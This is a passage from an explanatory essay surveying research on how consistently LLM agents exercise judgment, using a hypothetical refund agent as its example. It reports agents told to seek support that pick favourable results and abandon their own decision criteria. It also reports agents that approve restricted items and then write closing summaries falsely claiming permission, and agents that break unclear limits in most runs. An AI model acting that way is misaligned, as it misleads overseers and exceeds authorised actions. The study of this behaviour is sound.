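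Differences in design could explain the conflict. Miao and colleagues compared two opposing beliefs, which should produce a larger gap than comparing one belief with none. Their agents also saw the results of each round before planning the next and had to pick a single result, so a small preference could influence their choices many times. Alizadeh's agents planned their analysis before running it, and the researchers averaged all the agents' estimates.

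The belief clearly should not have affected the analyses, because the prompt also told Miao's agents to analyze the data rigorously and nobody asked them to defend a position. A second AI system found no major error in 86% of the analyses, and a majority of human experts passed 78% of a smaller sample. A reviewer who saw only one of these reports would therefore be unlikely to notice that the belief had influenced it.

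### A new reading or a new objective?

The instruction to seek support had a much larger effect on Claude Code, and unusually, it mainly changed the agent's verdicts rather than its estimates. Supportive verdicts rose from 10% to 90%, while the share of estimates that were negative and statistically significant rose only from 18.7% to 26.0%, within the margin of error.

Alizadeh and colleagues attribute this mainly to missing decision rules. Under the ordinary prompt, 11 of Claude Code's 20 plans stated in advance what would count as support, such as at least four of six estimates being negative and significant. Under the new instruction, only 8 did. But their own counts suggest that missing rules are at most a partial explanation. None of the 11 runs with a rule found support under the ordinary prompt, while at least 6 of the 8 did under the new instruction. Having a rule no longer kept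 the agent from finding support, because in some runs it adopted a looser criterion or ignored the stricter one it had written.

There is a strong case that the agent received a different objective rather than interpreting the same one differently. Under the ordinary prompt, it is asked whether the data support a hypothesis, while with the added sentence it is asked for the results that fit the hypothesis best. A lawyer who writes a one-sided brief at a client's request hasn't changed her view of what counts as evidence. The same applies to the model that gave different advice on breaking a contract once it was told to act as the client's attorney.

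But the ordinary prompt was still in place, including the instruction "Do not tune results" and the requirement to justify the verdict, so the combined instructions could be read in two ways. An agent could select the most favorable results and still report that the evidence as a whole gives no support, or it could apply the added sentence to the verdict as well. Claude Code's behavior fits the second reading, and Codex's mostly fits the first, although Codex may just have given the added sentence little weight. Neither result is a good example of irrelevant sensitivity, because the added sentence changed the objective, and an instruction to look for support is supposed to make some difference.

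Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, separated the effects of the two kinds of prompt in about 5,000 runs with four models and three datasets. Describing the hypothesis as plausible instead of implausible had a modest effect on how often the agents found support for it, while telling them to look for support had a much larger effect. The rate was 34 to 66 percentage points higher, depending on the dataset, with the prompt most strongly worded in favor of finding support than with the most skeptical one.

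For the refund company, the corresponding prompts might be "we think most complaints are exaggerated" and "find defensible grounds to refuse". An agent that refuses more refunds under the second prompt is doing what the company asked. But if the first prompt leads it to refuse more refunds even when the records prove the customer's story, the company has changed its agent's verdicts without meaning to.

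### What counts as "landscaping"?

Some American judges have asked language models what a disputed word means to ordinary people. Judge Kevin Newsom described doing so in a 2024 opinion in *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.*, a dispute over whether installing an in-ground trampoline was "landscaping". If a model has one reading of the word, its answer should stay the same when the judge rephrases the question.

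In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) tested whether rewording a question changes a model's answer, using 138 insurance scenarios, 15 models and nine forms of the question. One form asked whether the insurance covered the policyholder, "yes or no". Others reversed the options, inserted "not", or asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement. The researchers read the probabilities of the possible answers instead of sampling one, so the results did not depend on random word choice. Only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario produced the same verdict under all nine forms.

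Much of this inconsistency may come from the wording of the questions rather than the meaning of "landscaping". One form asked whether the model disagreed with the statement that John is *not* covered, which the researchers admit is hard even for people. A model could apply the word consistently and still mishandle the negatives. Three models gave the same verdict in all 138 scenarios when asked the plain question, so their answers did not depend on the facts. A model that answers "yes" to everything will contradict itself as soon as the question contains "not". Leaving out the four forms that most often produced a minority verdict raised the rate of unanimity to 33%.

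GPT-4 was more consistent than the overall figure suggests. In 68 of the 138 scenarios, it gave the same verdict under at least eight of the nine forms, and in 125 it did so under at least seven. A single reading would predict most of its verdicts, but not reliably enough for use in court.

Purushothama and colleagues also describe earlier work by the legal scholar Jonathan Choi, who tried 2,000 paraphrases of each of five interpretive questions and found that the answers depended heavily on phrasing. In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein argue from worked examples that small changes to a model, its settings or its input can change answers that would decide a case. A party can therefore keep rephrasing a question until the model gives the answer the party wants. Customers could do the same to the refund agent by sharing the letters that worked.

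Most of the models in the insurance test were small, and newer ones have replaced them all, including GPT-4. GPT-5 decided every version correctly in the choice-of-law experiment, but that experiment varied the facts of the case and not the form of the question, so it doesn't show that the problem has gone away. A newer model might also handle negatives perfectly and still change its answer about trampolines when a judge describes the job differently.

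### Separating wording from noise

To tell the effect of wording from chance, a tester runs one wording many times, then runs another wording of the same request equally often. If the agent pays with probability *p*₁ under one wording and *p*₂ under the other, two runs disagree with these probabilities:

- same wording, averaged over the two: *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)
- different wordings: *p*₁(1 − *p*₂) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₁)

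Subtracting the first line from the second leaves (*p*₁ − *p*₂)². This difference is zero when wording has no effect, however much the agent's answers vary between runs. In the earlier example of a harsh outcome under the company's terms, the chance of a refund was 0.30 with one wording and 0.70 with the other. Two runs with the same wording disagree 42% of the time, and two runs with different wordings disagree 58% of the time. The difference is 0.16, which equals (0.30 − 0.70)².

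A gap that large is clear in 100 runs of each wording. When both rates are near 50%, a gap of 5 percentage points takes about 800 runs of each to reach twice its standard error. Twenty runs, as in the immigration experiment, can detect only large effects.

In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran this test on four models and three sets of questions, with seven wordings per question and five samples per wording. Correctness differed more often between wordings than between repeated samples in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and question set. The exception was a model that got only about 1% of the questions right, which left little room for its results to vary. On one set of questions, Qwen-3 8B's correctness differed in 6.6% of repeated samples and 17.2% of answers to different wordings. By the formula above, the excess of 10.6 points corresponds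 to a typical gap of about 33 percentage points between two wordings. Because the four models are small or old, the method is more useful than the numbers for studying a current agent.

*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) reports a larger difference in models that watch a robot and score its progress. The average standard deviation of their scores was 0.09 when an instruction was repeated ten times and 0.52 when it was paraphrased.

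A test that compares the effects of chance and wording on answers should use the same settings for both. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) measures the effect of chance with ten random seeds on one prompt, and the effect of wording with 30 prompts at temperature zero. Lowering the temperature can make answers depend more on wording, so comparing the two figures may exaggerate the effect of wording.

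Finding out which feature of a letter matters takes more than two wordings. Paraphrasing can change the size of an effect without changing its direction. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) found that every paraphrase of an instruction to try several approaches made coding agents reason more, by anywhere from threefold to nearly sevenfold. If the refund company suspects that reproach costs customers money, it should write several reproachful letters and several plain ones, all with the same facts, and run each many times. If the reproachful letters do worse as a group, the tone is probably responsible. If the results vary as much within each group as between the groups, the agent is responding to some other detail of the phrasing.

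## Different answers to different facts: what counts as case-by-case judgment

Suppose the company has removed the effects of noise and wording, so its agent always gives the same verdict on the same facts. The agent still pays some customers and refuses others. That could be because it judges each case, or because it looks up every request in a fixed set of rules. We can't tell which from how much its verdicts vary, as the agent that paid customers by surname showed.

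### Five tests

An agent that used case-by-case judgment would pass five tests:

- Relevance: its verdict changes when a fact that bears on the objective changes. The refund agent pays a customer who spent the return period in hospital and refuses one who spent it on holiday.
- Stability: its verdict stays the same when only other things change. The agent pays the hospital customer whether her letter is polite or rude.
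- Like cases: it treats cases alike when they share the relevant facts. If it pays Monday's hospital customer, it also pays Tuesday's, who was in a different hospital and bought different goods.
- True reasons: the reasons it gives are the ones that moved the verdict. If the agent says it paid because of the hospital stay, it would have refused the same customer without one.
- Open questions: it can leave a question undecided. The agent can ask a manager what "unfairly" means before it pays anyone.

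The grades for relevance and stability depend on which reading the tester uses. On the narrow reading, an agent that pays because of a hospital stay fails the stability test.

### What a rulebook can do

Suppose the company replaces its sentence about unfair treatment with a ten-page rulebook. One rule grants a late refund if the customer spent at least the last seven days of the return period in hospital and sent the goods back within three days of leaving. An agent that applied the rulebook perfectly would respond to the length of the stay, ignore the tone of the letter and treat identical stays identically. It would pass the tests for relevance, stability and like cases, even though the company had fixed its reading before any customer wrote in.

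An agent can therefore give different verdicts on different facts and still be the system that premise 4 describes, as long as one reading of the objective produces all the verdicts. GPT-4o's decisions in the war-crimes appeal, which followed precedent and ignored sympathy, fit that description.

A detailed rule limits the harm from a mistake. If the company would have wanted to count hospital stays of four days or more, the seven-day rule wrongly excludes only customers who stayed four, five or six days, though every instance turns them away.

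### Breaking a rule for your family

Moral dilemmas are a harder test of how a language model responds to facts, because nobody gives it a rulebook for them. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) gave 22 models 302 dilemmas in which one of two actions breaks a moral rule. In one, a gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader.

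The researchers then changed the story in up to three ways. One change spelled out the consequences, saying the killing could prevent innocent deaths and further crimes. Another described suffering, with the hostages' terrified screams on a recording. The third made the hostages "your family". Each model answered every version 60 times, across three forms of the question and both orders of the options. Averaging these answers removed much of the effect of wording.

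Nearly every model became more likely to break the rule, usually by 5 to 15 percentage points. Spelling out the consequences had the largest average effect. An average shift of 10 points could mean that a model moved slightly on every dilemma or that it reversed its verdict on one in ten. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1 were decisive on the original dilemmas but often reversed their verdicts when the new version stressed consequences or suffering. A single reading, such as "break the rule when that clearly prevents more harm", could produce this pattern.

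The relevance of the added details is debatable. Anyone would expect hostages to be frightened, so the screams add little information. Philosophers disagree about whether people may do more for their relatives than for strangers. If they may, a model that changes its answer for "your family" passes the relevance test; otherwise, it fails the stability test. The refund case is easier, because the agent's decision shouldn't depend on whether the hospital customer is the manager's sister.

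Sauter and Schirmer also acknowledge that they did not test morally irrelevant changes. Some of the shift might come from adding any sentence to the story. They could have measured this by adding a remark about the weather at the same place. This doubt applies less to the family version, because it mostly replaces a few words.

To compare the models with people, the researchers asked 132 volunteers about 20 of the dilemmas. The volunteers also shifted toward breaking the rule, by 12 points for family, 11 for suffering and 8 for consequences. Most models instead responded most strongly to consequences.

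The models and the volunteers also seemed to disagree about which dilemmas called for a different answer. The researchers measured this with a rank correlation, which is 1 when the same dilemmas change both groups' answers most and about 0 when there is no relation. For GPT-5.1, the correlations were 0.06 for consequences, 0.11 for suffering and 0.03 for family. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, they were 0.40, 0.20 and 0.09.

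These figures probably exaggerate the disagreement. Each volunteer saw only one version of each dilemma, so about 33 people judged each version. The shift on a single dilemma therefore has a standard error of about 12 points, as large as the average shift. Even a model that matched the volunteers' views exactly would correlate only moderately with data this noisy. With 20 dilemmas, chance alone can also move a correlation by about 0.2 in either direction.

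Newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic shifted less than their older ones, while newer open models such as Llama and DeepSeek shifted more. GPT-5.1 shifted by only 3 to 6 points, whether or not it reasoned before answering. This is some evidence that leading developers' models now stick more firmly to a stated rule. The smaller shifts may also reflect the models' near-certainty on the original dilemmas, as with GPT-5's advice on breaking a contract.

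When a dilemma included an explicit command, such as a military order to stand down while civilians were in danger, the added details changed the volunteers' answers a lot but barely changed the models' answers. If the same holds for the refund agent, a line in its prompt such as "no refunds after day 30" could outweigh a hospital letter that would persuade many human clerks.

### The letter and the purpose of a rule

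A clerk who pays the hospital customer despite the deadline might say the deadline wasn't meant for such customers. *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models* (Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan, 2026) tested whether models distinguish a rule's text from its purpose as people do. In one scenario, a restaurant bans dogs to stop noisy pets from disturbing customers.

| Who comes in | Breaks the text? | Defeats the purpose? |
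|---|---|---|
| A woman with a noisy dog | Yes | Yes |
| A blind man with a trained guide dog | Yes | No |
| A woman with a squawking parrot | No | Yes |
| Colleagues having dinner | No | No |

The hospital customer's case is like that of the man with the guide dog. She missed the deadline, but if its purpose is to stop people from using goods for months and then returning them, she didn't defeat that purpose.

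In the first experiment, 115 people and four models rated how strongly they agreed that each visitor had broken the rule. Some saw scenarios that were already on the internet, and others saw new ones that the researchers published only after the models' training data ended. The rule's text and its purpose both affected the ratings of the people and of every model. People gave the text slightly less weight on the new scenarios than on the old ones, which the researchers hadn't predicted. All four models showed the same shift, which memory of published answers can't easily explain.

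A second experiment used four newer models and varied the system prompt and the direction of the rating scale. These changes had measurable effects, but text and purpose still influenced the ratings in every version. Each model's ratings correlated with people's average ratings at 0.77 or higher, with a median of 0.91. On these scenarios, the models did well on relevance and fairly well on stability.

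The models did less well when the prompt mentioned time. Nunes and colleagues told some instances that they had only four seconds to answer and told others to reflect for 15 seconds. Time pressure changes people's verdicts because it gives them less chance to think. These models wrote a single number either way, so the instruction didn't change how much computation they did. It still affected the verdicts of all four newer models and two of the four older ones. A customer who demands an answer within ten minutes might influence the refund agent in the same way.

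The last experiment varied how much five recent models reasoned before answering. This made no detectable difference for most of them, although Claude Sonnet 5 gave the text somewhat less weight as it reasoned more.

Weighing purpose against text looks more like judgment than applying a deadline does. Yet a formula can do it:

rating = *a* + *bT* + *cP* + *dTP*

*T* is 1 if the visitor broke the text, *P* is 1 if the visitor defeated the purpose, and each is 0 otherwise. The researchers analyzed their data with a more elaborate version of this formula. A model that keeps the weights *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* constant has one reading of what rules require, even though that reading takes account of purpose. Ratings also varied less among instances of each model than among people, even after the researchers chose temperatures to match the variation as closely as possible.

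### Changing the reading to fit the case

Unlike this formula, a judge can change how she understands a rule because of the case in front of her. Caputo says judges clarify a rule's meaning by applying it to one case after another. He quotes the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who said lawmakers can't finish that work in advance because of "our relative ignorance of fact" and "our relative indeterminacy of aim".

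The refund company had both problems. When it wrote "unfairly", nobody there imagined a customer spending the whole return period in hospital, so nobody decided whether keeping deadlines mattered more than not penalizing people for bad luck. A longer rulebook wouldn't have helped, because the company had no answer to write down, so whoever decides the hospital request also decides which of the two matters more to the company.

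Suppose the agent starts with the narrow reading, considers the hospital request and concludes that it is unfair to hold a customer to a deadline she couldn't meet. It should then also pay a customer whose town was cut off by floods for a month. It should still refuse a nurse at the hospital who forgot to return her goods. Its decision should depend on whether the customer could have met the deadline, not on whether the request mentions a hospital.

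A tester can check for this by giving the agent the flood request and the nurse's request on their own, many times each, and then repeating both after the agent has dealt with the hospital request. If the agent has revised its reading, it will pay the flood customer more often than before but won't pay the nurse more often. If it pays both more often, it has only become more generous or is copying its last verdict.

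The model's fixed weights already determine how it will revise its reading, but that doesn't rule out case-by-case judgment. A judge's habits of mind may also make her decisions predictable, and a rule that predicts them doesn't show that she isn't judging. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) modeled the decisions of individual judges with explicit rules and found that the rules for one judge did not explain the decisions of two others. The argument about courts and AI systems depends more on whether a difficult case can change how the agent decides later ones. The refund agent can learn from a case only within a single context, unless the company stores its verdicts and shows them to later instances.

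### Do models follow past outcomes or past facts?

Showing an agent similar past cases is an obvious way to make it treat like cases alike. In *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how such cases affect a model's decisions. They gave a model a written policy, a request and three past cases, each with its facts and a recorded outcome. They could change the facts or the outcomes while keeping the new request the same.

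In one example, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash decided a refund request to the game store Steam. The customer had bought a game nine days earlier and played it for three hours, and wanted a refund because an update had removed the cooperative mode that Steam had advertised. The policy guarantees refunds only for under two hours of play and leaves other requests to discretion. The model also had a record of three past requests, which were nearly identical to the new one except that each had a feature that counted against a refund: one was for in-game currency, one came from a customer whose ban forfeited the right to a refund, and one came from a customer who had played for 120 hours. The model refused the new request in all six runs when the record listed the past requests as denied, and approved it in all six when the record listed them as approved.

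The main experiment used 65 requests under nine policies. All were close calls, which DeepSeek, without past cases, had sometimes approved and sometimes denied. The table shows how often it approved them.

| Recorded outcome | Past cases that deserved approval | Past cases that deserved denial |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 44.1% | 73.6% |
| None shown | 33.1% | 59.2% |
| Denied | 5.6% | 28.7% |

Changing the recorded outcomes from "denied" to "approved" raised the approval rate by about 42 points on average. But with no outcomes shown, DeepSeek's approval rate was 26 points lower when the facts of the past cases justified approval than when they justified denial. One explanation is that three hours of play looks worse next to three customers who each played for less than two. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, showed slightly smaller versions of both effects.

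Yao and colleagues used three people's judgments of some of the requests to check whether the facts helped the model notice weak requests, which might make their effect reasonable. The effect was about 25 points on requests these people would have approved and 23 on those they would have denied, so the facts didn't simply correct the model's mistakes.

Following a past outcome can be good reasoning. If Steam refunded a customer after 120 hours of play, it would be odd to refuse one with the same complaint after three hours. Lawyers call this an argument *a fortiori*. Likewise, a company that has refused a strong request has some reason to refuse a weaker one. But a past outcome offers little guidance when the new request is stronger than one that was refused or weaker than one that was approved.

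The table allows a rough check of whether DeepSeek made this distinction. Recorded denials lowered its approval rate by about 28 percentage points when the past cases were stronger than the new request, and by about 31 when they were weaker. Recorded approvals raised it by about 14 points when the past cases were weaker and 11 when they were stronger. So past outcomes affected DeepSeek's decisions about as much where the argument fails as where it works. The check is only rough because a rate that has already fallen to 5.6% has little room to fall further.

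Recorded outcomes affected the model's decisions more when the cases were more similar. When Yao and colleagues replaced the near-copies with past cases based on a different request under the same policy, the effect of the recorded outcomes fell from 43 points to 9. The effect of the facts fell only from 29 points to 22, a drop that could be due to chance.

A company that builds a database of past refund decisions to make its agent consistent might find that the agent refuses more people. DeepSeek approved 55.1% of these requests without past cases. Given three past cases with their correct outcomes, it approved 44.1% when all three were approvals and 28.7% when all three were denials.

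An agent's own recent decisions can mislead it too. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents*, studied 13 small open models that handled queues of requests, including refunds large enough to need a manager's approval. After an agent correctly approved an item whose restriction had been lifted, it became more likely to approve a similar item that was still restricted. The effect was large in some models and close to zero in others. When the researchers edited the record so that the agent appeared to have skipped the first item, the agent also skipped the second more often.

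These agents treated two items as alike because they looked alike, although the items differed in the one fact that mattered. Paying the nurse because of the hospital customer is the same mistake. A court can also make it, but the losing party's lawyer has a strong incentive to point out the difference.

### Checking a stated reason

If a manager could trust an agent's explanation, it would help her tell a revised reading from a copied verdict. She can test a stated reason by removing it. Suppose the agent says it gave the refund because of the hospital stay. She runs the request again with the stay replaced by a holiday and everything else unchanged. If the chance of a refund falls from 90% to 10%, the hospital stay was a real reason for the decision. If it falls only to 85%, the decision depended mostly on something else.

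Removing one reason at a time can go wrong when two reasons are each enough on their own. If the customer was in hospital and the goods were also faulty, the agent may still pay when the hospital stay is removed from the case, even though the stay alone would have been enough. The manager then has to remove each reason separately and both together.

In the Steam example, DeepSeek's stated reason for approving the refund included "similar past cases". Those cases did affect the verdict, because changing only their outcomes changed it. Other explanations match the models' judgments less well. Nunes and colleagues read a small sample of the reasoning that models wrote before judging whether someone had broken a rule. Most of it discussed the rule's text and little mentioned its purpose, even in cases like the squawking parrot, where only the purpose was at stake. Yet purpose affected the ratings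 of every model they tested.

Some agents that wrongly approved restricted items also gave false reasons. Tian and colleagues found that these agents wrote in their closing summaries that the restricted item had permission, when that permission belonged to the earlier item. A manager who read only such a summary would think the agent had checked.

### Asking, guessing and stopping

When an instruction doesn't settle a case, an agent can ask someone, guess or stop. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) calls a guess "interpretation-level misalignment" when the instruction has several plausible interpretations and the agent acts on one without asking. In the paper's example, a user tells an agent to "handle" a payment request, and the agent pays it, although the user might have wanted to reject it.

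In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents ask questions when a task is unclear. They removed details from clear tasks to make 285 unclear ones and gave the agents a tool to question a simulated user. How often agents asked depended heavily on both the model and the type of task.

| Model | Runs with a question, tasks using many software tools | Runs with a question, programming tasks |
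|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 0% |

Asking questions often helped. On the tasks using many tools, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded at least once in three attempts on 78% of tasks when it had a tool for asking questions, and on 47% when it didn't. But more questions aren't always better. Agents could work out the missing detail themselves in about a third of the programming tasks, and a model grading the questions judged that GPT-5.2 had asked too much in 38% of the runs in which it asked anything.

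The agents also took some account of how much a question would bother the user. Over 300 runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions when its prompt described a user waiting to answer them, and 124 when it described a busy executive. It asked more often when the missing detail was essential. This is a reasonable way to choose when to let someone else decide, but it also means a company can discourage useful questions by telling its agent not to bother people.

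Vague wording may be harder for agents to notice than missing information. Pu and colleagues found that agents often made confident but wrong assumptions when a phrase such as "the file" replaced a detail, while deleting the detail could make the gap easier to see. The refund instruction has this problem because "unfairly" looks like a complete criterion.

In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) separated unclear goals from unclear limits on what an agent may do. They ran newer models, including two versions of GPT-5.6, on 48 tasks in clear and unclear versions. They combined each model with four harnesses, the software that assembles a model's context and runs its tools, for 20,160 runs in total.

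| What was unclear | Finished the task | Kept within the limits | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| The goal was ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| The limits were ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| The limits were missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

The last row is an unfair test of judgment, because an agent can't be expected to obey a limit that nobody mentioned. The row for ambiguous limits is more informative. In that condition, agents finished nearly as many tasks as when everything was clear, but broke the intended limits in more than half of their runs. Huang and colleagues conclude that agents rarely ask when limits are unclear. The refund agent is in a similar position, because it knows that its job is to process refunds, but the word that limits whom it may pay is unclear.

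Across all the unclear versions, agents asked a question in about 9% to 11% of runs with three of the harnesses and in 27% with the fourth. The harness affected this rate more than the model did. The special tool for asking may partly explain the higher rates in Pu and colleagues' experiment. A company can therefore make its agent more willing to ask without changing the model.

Many experiments don't let a model leave a question open. Yao and colleagues required models to approve or deny every refund request, while the people who judged the same requests could answer "insufficient information". They agreed on that answer for only one request in 40, though, so the option may matter less for refunds than it seems.

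Courts can leave a question open. The US Supreme Court, for example, can decline to hear most of the cases people bring to it, which leaves the lower court's ruling in force. Similarly, if an agent stops without deciding, the hospital customer doesn't get her money, just as if the agent had refused. An agent that can ask its manager what the company meant has an advantage over a court, which usually can't ask the legislature what it meant by a word.

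A court can also decide the case and leave the wider question for later, as Sunstein's minimalists recommend. The refund agent's weights and prompt already determine how likely it is to pay a customer who was away on business, even if nobody has thought about such a customer. So although paying the hospital customer doesn't commit any other instance to paying the business traveler, the agent hasn't left that question open as a court does. To do so, it would have to recognize the traveler's request as a new question when it arrives, and then either think it through or pass it to someone who can.

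## What the variation adds up to over many decisions

A very large company may receive a million requests like the hospital customer's, and what it gains or loses depends on their combined outcome. That outcome can stray further from what the company expects if the agent's decisions go wrong together than if they go wrong separately.

If a million people each toss a fair coin, very close to 500,000 of the coins come up heads. If one person tosses a coin once and writes the result down a million times, the number of heads recorded is either zero or a million, even though each entry had a 50% chance of being heads. The million copied entries carry as much information as a single toss. Most sets of decisions lie between these extremes.

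### The effective number of decisions

Let *r* be the correlation between any two of *n* decisions. It is 0 when the decisions are independent and 1 when they always agree. If each decision has variance *v*, the average of all *n* has variance

*v*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*

as *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives by adding up the variances and covariances. The average of *k* independent decisions has variance *v*/*k*. Setting the two equal gives

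*k* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

This *k* is the effective number of decisions, the number of independent decisions that would carry as much information as the *n* correlated ones. As *n* grows, *k* approaches 1/*r*, so with a correlation of 0.1, even a billion decisions carry no more information than ten independent ones. The formula treats every pair of decisions as equally correlated. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) adds that the formula gives the variance of raw average errors directly only when all the errors have the same variance.

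In case B, where the company kept to its terms but the outcome was harsh, the agent pays 30% of the time under one wording and 70% under the other. Suppose these are two versions of the company's own instruction, and the company picks one at random for every instance's system prompt. Two customers then both get refunds with probability 0.30² = 0.09 under one version and 0.70² = 0.49 under the other, or 0.29 on average. If the two decisions were independent, the probability would be 0.25. The excess of 0.04 is the wording part of the variance in case B. Dividing it by the total variance, 0.25, gives a correlation of 0.16, so a million decisions count as

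1,000,000 / (1 + 999,999 × 0.16) ≈ 6.25

or about six.

This correlation exists only across deployments, for someone who doesn't yet know which version the company will choose. Once the company has chosen, the decisions are independent again, and it makes either about 300,000 refunds or about 700,000, give or take about 460, so chance could not plausibly move it from one total to the other. The million decisions measure the company's own refund rate very precisely, but they provide no more information about the average rate across both versions than six decisions would if the company chose a version afresh before each one.

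To a researcher who tests many versions of the instruction, the agent therefore seems to have several readings of "unfairly", while the company's customers are affected by only one. At 70%, that reading is more a strong leaning than a strict reading, since the agent still refuses 300,000 people. If the company always took the agent's more likely answer, the correlation would be 1, and either every hospital customer would get a refund or none would.

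Messing distinguishes two kinds of variation. The first shrinks as a researcher averages over more questions, prompts and repetitions. The second comes from the model, the temperature and the scoring method, and shrinks only when the researcher tries several of each. But a company that uses a single prompt can't average over prompts, however many requests it handles.

Lowering the temperature makes the correlation stronger. In case B, halving the temperature raises *r* from 0.16 to about 0.48, so a million decisions count as about two independent ones. Feng and colleagues' figures for their Qwen model imply a larger increase, from about 0.03 at a temperature of 1 to about 0.90 at zero, ignoring the effect of the order in which the model saw the two answers. A million verdicts under one prompt would then count as about 32 independent verdicts at a temperature of 1, and barely more than one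 at zero.

The correlation also depends on what the researcher measures. Haase and Gonnermann-Müller (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, found that prompts explained 36% of the variation in how original the models' ideas were, and sampling explained 11%. For the number of ideas, prompts explained only 4% and sampling 34%. For a company that has already chosen its model, these figures imply a correlation of roughly 0.8 for originality and 0.1 for quantity. A company therefore can't assume that a value of *r* measured on another task will hold for refunds.

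### When customers choose the words

The result is different when the two wordings come from the customers. If each customer is equally likely to write either kind of letter, independently of the others, the correlation is zero and the company makes about 500,000 refunds, give or take 500. Unlike the effect of the company's own wording, the effects of customers' phrasing tend to average out.

However, only the total averages out, and customers who wrote the unlucky kind of letter still get fewer refunds. If the company meant the broad reading, the agent wrongly refuses about 500,000 people. If the company instead picks one version of the instruction at random, the number of wrongful refusals is equally likely to be 300,000 or 700,000, so the average is also 500,000. Correlation changes how much the total can vary, but not its average.

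The wider range matters when a large loss is disproportionately harmful. Suppose the company meant the narrow reading and would go bankrupt if it made 600,000 mistaken refunds. It would go bankrupt half the time with one randomly chosen instruction, but practically never with independent letters.

Customers' letters may also be less independent than they look. If a consumer website publishes a template, or many customers ask the same AI system to write their complaints, the letters will share phrasing and some of the correlation will return.

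### Harms that need only one act

The harm from mistaken refunds adds up, since the thousandth costs about as much as the first. With some other acts, the first does most of the harm. If the refund agent sends the whole customer database to a stranger, sending it again adds little harm.

Suppose the chance of such an act is one in a million each time the agent acts, and the agent acts a million times. If the actions are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is

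1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.63

With perfect correlation, the chance is only one in a million, but then every action is a disaster.

A small correlation between actions is enough to change the result over many decisions. If 99 of every 100 possible prompts make the act impossible and the remaining one raises its chance to one in 10,000, the overall chance per action is still one in a million, and the correlation between actions is only about 0.0001.

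| Arrangement | Chance of at least one disaster | Average number of disasters if there is one |
|---|---|---|
| Independent actions | 63% | 1.6 |
| One dangerous prompt in 100 | 1% | 100 |
| Perfect correlation | 0.0001% | 1,000,000 |

The expected number of disasters is one in every row. If the disasters are mistaken refunds, the rows are therefore equally costly on average. If they are database leaks, the rows differ in expected harm, because a second leak adds little to the first. Correlation makes it less likely that any leak happens, so the arrangement with no shared mistake is the most dangerous of the three.

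Testing would also be most likely to miss the danger when actions are independent, since a thousand test runs would have about a 0.1% chance of revealing it. If the company has picked the dangerous prompt, a thousand runs with that prompt have about a 10% chance. With perfect correlation, a single run would be enough to reveal it.

### Copies of one model

Researchers have measured correlations between models mostly by giving several of them the same questions. The shared cause in these experiments is the question, whereas in the refund example it was the company's instruction, so a value of *r* from one case can't be used for the other. The experimental values are relevant when a company wants several instances to vote on one request.

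Begin, Gho and colleagues found in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) that ten copies of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters. The copies traded in a simulated prediction market, where each could bet on one of two answers to a question about a common misconception. Their errors had a correlation of 0.70. The equivalent number of independent forecasters stayed between 1.4 and 1.5 as the number of copies rose from five to 40, and the market of ten was no more accurate than a single copy.

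Copies that answered separately had an average correlation of 0.68 across four small models, almost the same as traders who could see the current price. This suggests that the traders' correlation did not come mainly from following each other. In Llama, raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 lowered the correlation from 0.85 to 0.54, which still left ten copies equivalent to only 1.7 independent ones.

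Preference training seems to be a major cause. In this training, a developer shows the model pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely. Begin and colleagues compared versions of the open Tulu 3 model from before and after preference training. The correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in the smaller model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in one with about nine times as many weights. The researchers suggest that the training concentrates a model's probability on one favored answer, so separate runs choose the same answer more often. Newer and larger models might behave differently, and questions about misconceptions may produce more shared mistakes than refund requests would.

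### Different models

A company could instead have models from several developers vote, but this helps less than it would if the models made independent errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. The correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made their nine votes equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. At that correlation, adding more models could not raise the total above about 2.6.

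Even when all nine models agreed, as they did on 319 pairs, they were wrong about 9% of the time. Independent models with the same accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02% of the pairs they agreed on. Changing the prompt or the temperature made almost no difference to the effective number, and asking the models to reason step by step lowered it slightly, to 1.94.

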